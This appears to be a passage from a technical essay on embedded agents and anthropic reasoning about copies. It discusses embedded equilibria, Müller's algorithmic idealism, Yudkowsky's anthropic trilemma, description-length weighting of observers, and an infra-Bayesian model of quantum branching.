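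A decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate if it doesn't know the rules of the game. It then has to assign some probability $\alpha$ to the environment copying its actions. The threshold for cooperating is the same as before, but the agent falsely believes that its own move causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues think a large $\alpha$ is harder to justify here, and call the copying environment "ad hoc". However, Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that repeats the agent's action as the simplest possible one, so AIXI's prior should give it considerable weight. The evidence that a Cartesian agent won't cooperate is therefore weaker than the single-round calculation suggests.

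### New equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in the single-round dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, since a player could get 3 by defecting. Embedded agents need a different equilibrium concept because they don't assume that the others' policies would stay the same.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is the best one according to its beliefs about universes, and those beliefs assign correct probabilities to what actually happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about the effects of moves that the player never makes. In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the players know each other's policies and share a distribution over the universes that their relationship allows, such as having the same code or related genes. Each player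 can use this distribution to predict how the others would act if it made a move that it never makes. If copies always move alike under this distribution, a player expects a payoff of 1 from defecting instead of 2 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

The main theorems assume that every agent plans with the embedded method and has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. From some finite time on, play is then very likely to be close to an equilibrium, and the type depends on the setting:

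| Setting | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | Subjective embedded |
| Same, and all players have the same mixture of universes | Embedded |
| Unknown rewards and partly hidden events | Subjective correlated embedded |

In the correlated version, each player's private history works like a message it received before the rest of the game.

The result for unknown rewards is weak because, as Meulemans and colleagues prove, any deterministic policies in this setting form a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs. For example, a player with a "dogmatic" prior never departs from its policy, so it never learns that its fears are unfounded. Copies can therefore reach such an equilibrium without learning to cooperate or even acting sensibly.

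The theorems also need hypotheses that include the agent's own reasoning. Reflective oracles can provide these for embedded agents too. Meulemans and colleagues instead construct a *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture of programs that can consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that one exists for every prior of the required kind. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not fill in the probability that goes missing when programs stop printing. But all the agents must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

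### One history with two continuations

In the twin dilemma, the theorist has already given each player its own stream of actions and percepts. A universe describes the history of just one player, which Meulemans and colleagues call the "ego-agent". But the copies behind the street door and the courtyard door remember the same history, and the theory doesn't specify which of them is the ego-agent.

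The mixture still produces a forecast. Some programs continue the history with the street and others with the courtyard, and the shorter ones have more weight. If the street programs are 3 bits shorter, both instances expect the street with probability 8/9. Their combined logarithmic penalty is then about 3.3 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even forecast. The convergence theorems don't help here, because they assume a single true distribution over the agent's next observation. Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and joint AIXI have the same problem, since each also predicts a single stream.

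Newcomb's predictor is easier to handle. A universe can contain the predictor's simulation of the agent, which makes the agent's choice evidence about what is in the opaque box. An embedded agent that has learned this takes only that box. If both boxes are transparent, the agent fails for the same reason as Everitt and colleagues' evidential agents. Meulemans and colleagues mention theories that might avoid this, but set them aside because they are hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

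An agent that suspects it is the simulation can have one hypothesis that prints the real player's history and another that prints the simulation's. The weight of each hypothesis depends partly on the length of its bridge rule, which is the number of bits needed to locate that history in the world. A simulator like Mu could still exploit this, because a short bridge rule remains an advantage even when actions are part of the predicted string.

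## Do the physical facts settle which copy an agent should expect to be?

AIXI's embedded successors each predict a single stream of percepts, so someone has to specify which copy's stream it is. The physics may not settle this, though a physicalist might hope it does. Suppose a technician will copy an agent tonight, and the agent has a complete and correct description of the building, the machines and both instances. The description seems to leave nothing out, but it doesn't give the probability that the agent will become the copy behind the street door rather than the one behind the courtyard door.

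*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) presents this objection as a conversation in a hospital. A dying patient has paid a company to scan his brain and run it in a simulated world, and he asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor, a convinced physicalist, calls this a "non-question". The patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later, so the doctor sees nothing left for him to be unsure about.

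No experiment could help the patient. If the company scanned a thousand people and asked the simulations whether they had just woken from their deathbeds, all of them would say yes, even if the patients had died and the company had merely built clones with the patients' memories. Müller objects that the doctor's answer gives no guidance to someone who faces the procedure.

The patient's question also differs from the one a copy asks after waking. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that reasoning about observers is a special case of reasoning about any set of things subject to selection uncertainty. This describes a copy wondering which door it is behind, because it is one of two copies and doesn't know which. On the evening before, however, the patient already knows which agent it is, and no physical process will select one of its successors.

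### The anthropic trilemma

Yudkowsky (2009) uses a thought experiment in *The Anthropic Trilemma* to show the drawbacks of the possible answers. An agent that is a computer program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery. The ticket has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and every ticket wins in some branch of the world. The agent suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer starts a trillion copies of the agent, lets them see the win for ten seconds, and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the computer just restarts the agent.

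If three copies have three times as much experience as one, the winning branch has $10^{12}\cdot 10^{-9} = 1{,}000$ times the weight of the losing ones, so the agent should be 99.9% confident of waking up to a win. Yudkowsky considers five responses.

The agent could accept this conclusion. It would then have a kind of psychic power over its own future, which nobody else could detect.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the agent should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But an agent that sees a win after five seconds will almost certainly still see one ten seconds later. So if the chance of seeing a win after five seconds is 99.9%, then by the ordinary rules of probability the chance of seeing one after fifteen seconds must be at least about 99.9%, but on Bostrom's answer it is about one in a billion.

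The agent could also deny that it has a personal future at all. In five seconds there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, and on this view neither is more the present Yudkowsky's future self than the other. Selfishness would then make no sense. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that a truly selfish person could jump off a cliff, content that somebody else would hit the ground.

Another response is to deny that extra copies add weight, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does for copies with identical histories. Yudkowsky answers that the trick might still work if each of the trillion copies saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before merging. Denying that copies add weight also leads to the problem of Boltzmann brains in a universe large enough to contain a copy of everything. These are brains formed by random fluctuations, with false memories already in place.

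Yudkowsky's last response is that the trick fails in quantum mechanics, because when a quantum state splits into a trillion branches, the branches together have the same weight as the original, and merging them preserves the total too. He doesn't see what rule could do this for computers. Orseau's copy-centred agent handles splitting by dividing its weight among its copies, and one could add that merged copies pool their weights. But two identical programs on identical machines might then have different weights, just because somebody had copied the ancestors of one more often. That is an odd rule for a physicalist, since nothing about the two machines today would explain the difference.

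### Starting from the agent's present state

In his own answer, Müller gives up the assumption that an agent is one of the physical things that run it. He sets out this answer most fully in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), though his co-author, a philosopher, rejects it. In this theory, algorithmic idealism, an agent at any moment is a *self state*, an abstract pattern that includes its experiences and memories, conscious or not. The pattern has no location. A physical brain may represent it, as a hand can represent the number five, but the agent is not the brain, just as the number is not the hand.

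A law then acts directly on self states. In the simplest version, the "bit model", a self state is a finite string of bits $x$, and each moment adds one bit. The chance that the next bit is $b$ is

$$\mathbf{P}(b \mid x) = \frac{\mathbf{P}(xb)}{\mathbf{P}(x)}, \qquad \mathbf{P}(xb) = \mathbf{P}(x)\,\frac{\mathbf{M}(xb)}{\mathbf{M}(x0) + \mathbf{M}(x1)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{M}(x)$ is the weight that the Solomonoff prior gives to strings beginning with $x$, and the fraction on the right normalises this weight. A continuation that short programs can produce therefore has a high probability.

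Others use this formula to predict strings, but Müller interprets the numbers it gives as objective, though private, chances. They apply even to a self state that could not calculate anything. No outside record shows which transition occurred.

Suppose somebody duplicates Alice $n$ times in succession, and the two copies see different things each time. There are then $2^n$ agents, all equally conscious. If Alice begins in state $x$ and the $i$-th agent ends in state $y_i$, her chance of ending up as that agent is $\mathbf{P}(y_i \mid x)$. These chances needn't be equal. For example, the chance of seeing another one approaches 1 after a long string of ones. The same rule determines what an agent should expect in Orseau's universal environment, where one successor always sees a 0 and the other a 1. An agent whose whole state is a long string of zeros is right to expect another zero, even though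 one of its two successors sees a one.

The theory also implies that simulated agents should expect to "wake up" in some types of simulation but not in others, and that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the lives of its inhabitants. In the bit model no agent's life can end, because every string has two successors whose chances add up to 1. Survival therefore follows from the model's definition, whereas AIXI came to expect it from its record.

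### What the theorems establish

Müller published the bit model in 2020 along with two main results. The first concerns a computable world $W$ and a computable rule that tracks one string of bits in it, such as the state of a brain. Let $\mu_W$ be the probabilities that this string has in $W$, and $K(\mu_W)$ the length of the shortest program that simulates them. Then, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$,

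$$\mathbf{P}(y \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) - \mu_W(y \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) \to 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty.$$

In that case the agent's experience eventually looks as if the agent lived in $W$. Müller concludes that agents should expect to find themselves in a simple world with regular laws. But the guarantee for any particular world is weak. If $\mu_W$ takes 100 bits to describe, the theorem guarantees a probability of only about $10^{-30}$.

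The other result is about other people. A friend's brain is a pattern in your apparent world, so the laws of that world give chances for what you will see happen to her. Her own self state also gives chances for what she will experience next, and the theory doesn't assume that the two sets of chances agree. Müller proves that they converge if her state is much more complex than the shortest program for her behaviour in your world. If this condition fails, the two may differ. Müller calls cases where they differ "probabilistic zombies" and expects them in cases involving Boltzmann brains, some simulations, and death.

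These results are not much help to the agent that the technician will copy tonight. Changing the universal machine can multiply the probabilities by a constant factor, and the theory includes only claims that hold despite such a change. McQueen and Müller acknowledge that the bit model doesn't quite supply concrete numbers. It gives a rule of thumb that more compressible futures are more likely. The bit model also can't represent Yudkowsky's lottery, because its agents never forget, so each state has only one possible predecessor, while a merged agent would have a trillion. McQueen and Müller present the model as preliminary for this reason.

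### A realist's objections

McQueen and Müller's paper is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents write up their dispute together. They count the collaboration as a success if the critic concedes that the theory has a new answer to an objection, or if the advocate concedes that the theory needs new resources.

Müller's main argument is that his theory solves the Boltzmann brain problem. In some models of the universe, there are far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers with the same experiences. Anyone who gives every observer equal weight should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But then their beliefs about physics are probably false, including the physics that led to the conclusion. According to algorithmic idealism, you are neither kind of observer, because both represent the same self state. You can ask only what comes next, and on this theory the answer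 doesn't depend on the number of Boltzmann brains. An orderly continuation is more likely than a sudden flood of radiation because it is much more compressible.

McQueen replies that it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. They might be the chances that a self, which exists in addition to self states, jumps from one state to another. But if a relative you are talking to jumped into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain, you would still see the relative sitting there, and it would be unclear who you were now talking to. The same problem arises if surgeons move the two halves of a patient's brain into separate bodies and the patient has a chance of about one half of ending up in each. If the self jumps into one body, the other has no self, and nobody can tell which body that is.

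Alternatively, a self might be just a bundle of connected states. McQueen thinks this requires a physical world, because continuity in space and time connects the states. Abstract strings have no such continuity, and every possible continuation of a string exists. One could define a self by the most probable transitions, but then nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

Müller answers that the theory has no selves of either kind and treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question. He compares this with quantum theory, whose probabilities physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and compare the results, but nobody can do this for a private chance. Some of Alice's successors will remember a very atypical series and reject the theory. Müller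 says you are very unlikely to end up as one of them, but he is relying on the theory's own probabilities.

McQueen's other objection concerns what a self state includes. In one of Müller's examples, an insect crawling over the edge of a table doesn't know it is about to fall, but its nervous system contains enough information to predict this. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might also contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable and give it a high chance. Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains are statistically independent of their surroundings, since they arise by random fluctuation. The state of such a brain doesn't help compress what it is about to observe.

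This seems to deal with the typical Boltzmann brain. It doesn't settle how an agent should make predictions when it can access only part of its own state. Müller agrees that the theory needs more work on this question and on what its probabilities mean, but he doesn't think the postulates have to change. McQueen remains a realist.

### Weighing observers by description length

One can also keep the physical world and add a rule for weighting the observers in it. Hutter chose between theories of everything by the combined length of the physical laws and the rule that locates the observer. UDASSA (short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption") turns this total into a weight for each observer. If the shortest program that outputs an observer's momentary state has $\ell$ bits, the weight is about $2^{-\ell}$, and an agent reasons as if its state had been drawn at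 random with these weights.

Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to describe. Finding the copy on machine A takes another 200 bits, and finding the copy on machine B takes 203. The weights are $2^{-1200}$ and $2^{-1203}$, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the agent should expect to be A with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9. Somebody then offers the agent a deal in which A loses $1 and B gains $5. If both copies were equally likely, the deal would be worth $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac52 = 2$ dollars on average, and the agent would accept. With probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, it is worth $-\tfrac89 + \tfrac59 = -\tfrac13$ of a dollar, so the agent refuses.

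The three-bit difference may be unrelated to what either copy experiences. Specifying a region of space takes about one bit less each time the region's volume doubles, so the whole difference could arise because machine A is eight times as large as the other. Using a different universal machine could also reverse the difference.

The rule does better than counting in Yudkowsky's lottery. The trillion identical copies together get only about as much weight as one, as Mu's identical simulations did, so making them doesn't raise the agent's expectation of winning. However, the agent might still raise it by running the winner for ten seconds on an enormous machine, because that would shorten the program that locates the winner. Mu's attack on Kappa exploited the same advantage.

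Leuenberger, in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, turns description length into a theory of what an agent should value. An agent in mind-state $a$ should maximise

$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\,u(b), \qquad w(b \mid a) \approx 2^{-K(b \mid a)},$$

where $u(b)$ is the pleasure minus the suffering in mind-state $b$, and $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $b$ from $a$. The approximation holds only up to a constant factor. To decide whether to use a teleporter, the agent compares its state $A$ one day before the trip with its state $B$ one day after. It then does the same for two days without a trip and takes the ratio

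$$\frac{E_{\text{teleport}}[\,w(B \mid A)\,]}{E_{\text{stay}}[\,w(B \mid A)\,]}.$$

If this is close to 1, teleporting is an acceptable way to travel. If it is close to 0, teleporting amounts to suicide.

Leuenberger applies the same approach to the chance that we live in a simulation. With a million simulated people for every real one, counting people makes this nearly certain. But if locating a simulated mind takes 20 bits more than locating a real one, the million simulated people together weigh $10^6 \cdot 2^{-20} \approx 0.95$ times as much as the one real person, and the probability falls to about 49%. Nobody knows how many bits it actually takes to locate either kind of mind, and Leuenberger leaves approximating these numbers to future research.

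These weights don't quite answer the patient's question. They measure how easily one can compute $b$ from $a$, so yesterday's state may get a high weight as well as tomorrow's. They also apply to other people, and Leuenberger uses them to determine how selfish a rational agent should be. He argues that engineers could build artificial minds on hardware from which only a very long program could extract their states. Those minds would have weights close to 0, so people could exploit them freely, which is hard to accept.

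### Choosing without a chance of becoming anyone

A physicalist can reply that an agent doesn't need any of these numbers to make a choice. One commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* points out that updateless decision theory doesn't use them. He thinks anticipation is a product of evolution, and that once minds can copy and merge, dropping it will be harmless and keeping it may even be harmful. A commenter on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* adds that beliefs about such matters should make a difference to decisions, since otherwise one might as well believe anything.

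*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* tries this out by asking which trades of chocolate bars an agent would make, rather than what it expects to see. The agent's utility after being copied is its own if it survives and the average of the remaining copies' if it doesn't. Giving up one bar now so that a single copy gets two after a win is a bad trade, since the gain is only two bars divided by a million trillion. The agent can work this out from its values and the ordinary probabilities, without asking which copy it will be.

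This works for an agent that starts out with such values. Humans mostly don't, as the commenter on Yudkowsky's essay admits. Suppose somebody will torture you in an hour, and you can spend that hour making copies of yourself who won't be tortured. Each further copy helps if you care about the average copy, one is enough if you care only about the best-off, and copying is useless if you care about the worst-off. A person who just wants not to experience the torture has to turn that wish into one of these rules first, and the physical facts don't determine which one. Twelve years later, the commenter said he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

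Kosoy and Appel suggest a "theory of epiphenomena" for Cartesian agents like us, but they don't develop one. It would have to include a rule for how strongly an agent should expect to be each copy. Orseau's equal division, the weights by description length and Müller's chances could each serve as that rule.

An agent probably could not learn which rule is right. Suppose a technician copies an agent 100 times in succession, each time producing one copy that is easy to locate (A) and one that takes three more bits to locate (B). If every copy counts equally, a typical survivor remembers being A about 50 times. If A counts eight times as much as B, a typical survivor remembers being A about 89 times. But the physical process produces survivors with both kinds of memory whichever rule is correct, and each would take its own memories as confirmation. A rule can fit the memories of the copy that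 follows it without being a further fact about the world, as with the counting methods that Kosoy compares to frames of reference.

### Copies that see different quantum outcomes

Quantum measurement provides a test because physicists already know what probabilities a good theory should give. In the toy model of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the agent's memory tape records an observation at each step, and the agent's action then changes the quantum system. The tape and the system evolve together by the ordinary quantum law, with no collapse, so after one measurement with two equally likely results, the tape is in a superposition of "saw 0" and "saw 1".

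In this model, a physical state lists the results of every measurement that anyone could make on the agent and the system together. The hypothesis assumes the Born rule for each measurement separately. Quantum mechanics has no joint probabilities for measurements that exclude each other, so the hypothesis does not specify how their results are correlated. The question is whether the Born rule still holds for what the agent's instances see.

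Suppose the agent's policy is to go left whatever it sees. One measurement of the whole system has a result that occurs with probability 2/3 under this policy and never occurs under a policy that goes right on seeing 0. By the rule for the red and blue lamp, the probability that no instance sees 0 is at most 1/3. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measurement collapses the state to one result, this probability is 1/2. Considering every possible measurement lowers the limit to about 0.13. The same limit applies to the probability that no instance sees 1, so the world realises both copies with a probability of at least 0.73.

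The probability that some instance sees 0 is at least 0.87, and so is the probability that some instance sees 1. These add up to more than 1, so they aren't the chances of becoming one copy or the other.

How close the agreement is depends on the event. Let $q$ be the Born probability of a set of complete histories, and $N$ the highest probability that no instance observes any of them. The argument in the paper, which asks how well any measurement could tell two policies apart, gives

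$$1 - \sqrt{1-(1-q)^2} \;\le\; N \;\le\; 1-q.$$

| Born probability $q$ | Copenhagen probability that nobody sees it | Range for $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.986 to 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.859 to 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.134 to 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 to 0.01 |

If the agent makes 1,000 measurements like the first one, the Born probability of seeing fewer than 400 zeros is about one in ten billion. $N$ is above 0.9999, so the agent need not expect an instance with such a record. The model recovers the usual statistics for long records but not for a single measurement. The results still need rechecking for the non-monotonic version.

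Decisions follow the same pattern. If a selfish agent counts only its best-off instance, and its loss falls in proportion to its money, a $100 prize on one of two equally likely results is worth about $87 to it instead of $50. Over many rounds, the best achievable average loss approaches the Copenhagen value if the agent can always get from any situation to any other. The average loss can differ permanently from the Copenhagen value when the first result fixes everything that follows, as in an irreversible copying after which the street copy and the courtyard copy never change places.

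The model does settle one case in which belief in collapse leads observers to disagree. In the "Wigner's friend" thought experiment, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend acts the same way whatever she sees, quantum theory without collapse implies that Wigner is certain to get a particular result. A friend who believes that her measurement collapsed the state gives that result a probability of one half. In the infra-Bayesian model, the world is certain to realise Wigner's observation of that result, so the friend should plan for it.

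An instance may also have no successor. The highest probability that no instance has seen a given first result can be lower than the highest probability that no instance has seen any complete history that begins with it. The paper loosely describes this as branches "disappearing". The question "What will I see next?" has no answer for an instance without a successor, whereas under algorithmic idealism it always has one.

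In Yudkowsky's lottery, $q$ for a win is one in a billion, so $N$ is at least 0.99995. Starting a trillion copies after the win doesn't change $q$, so the agent has no more reason to expect that any instance of it will win.
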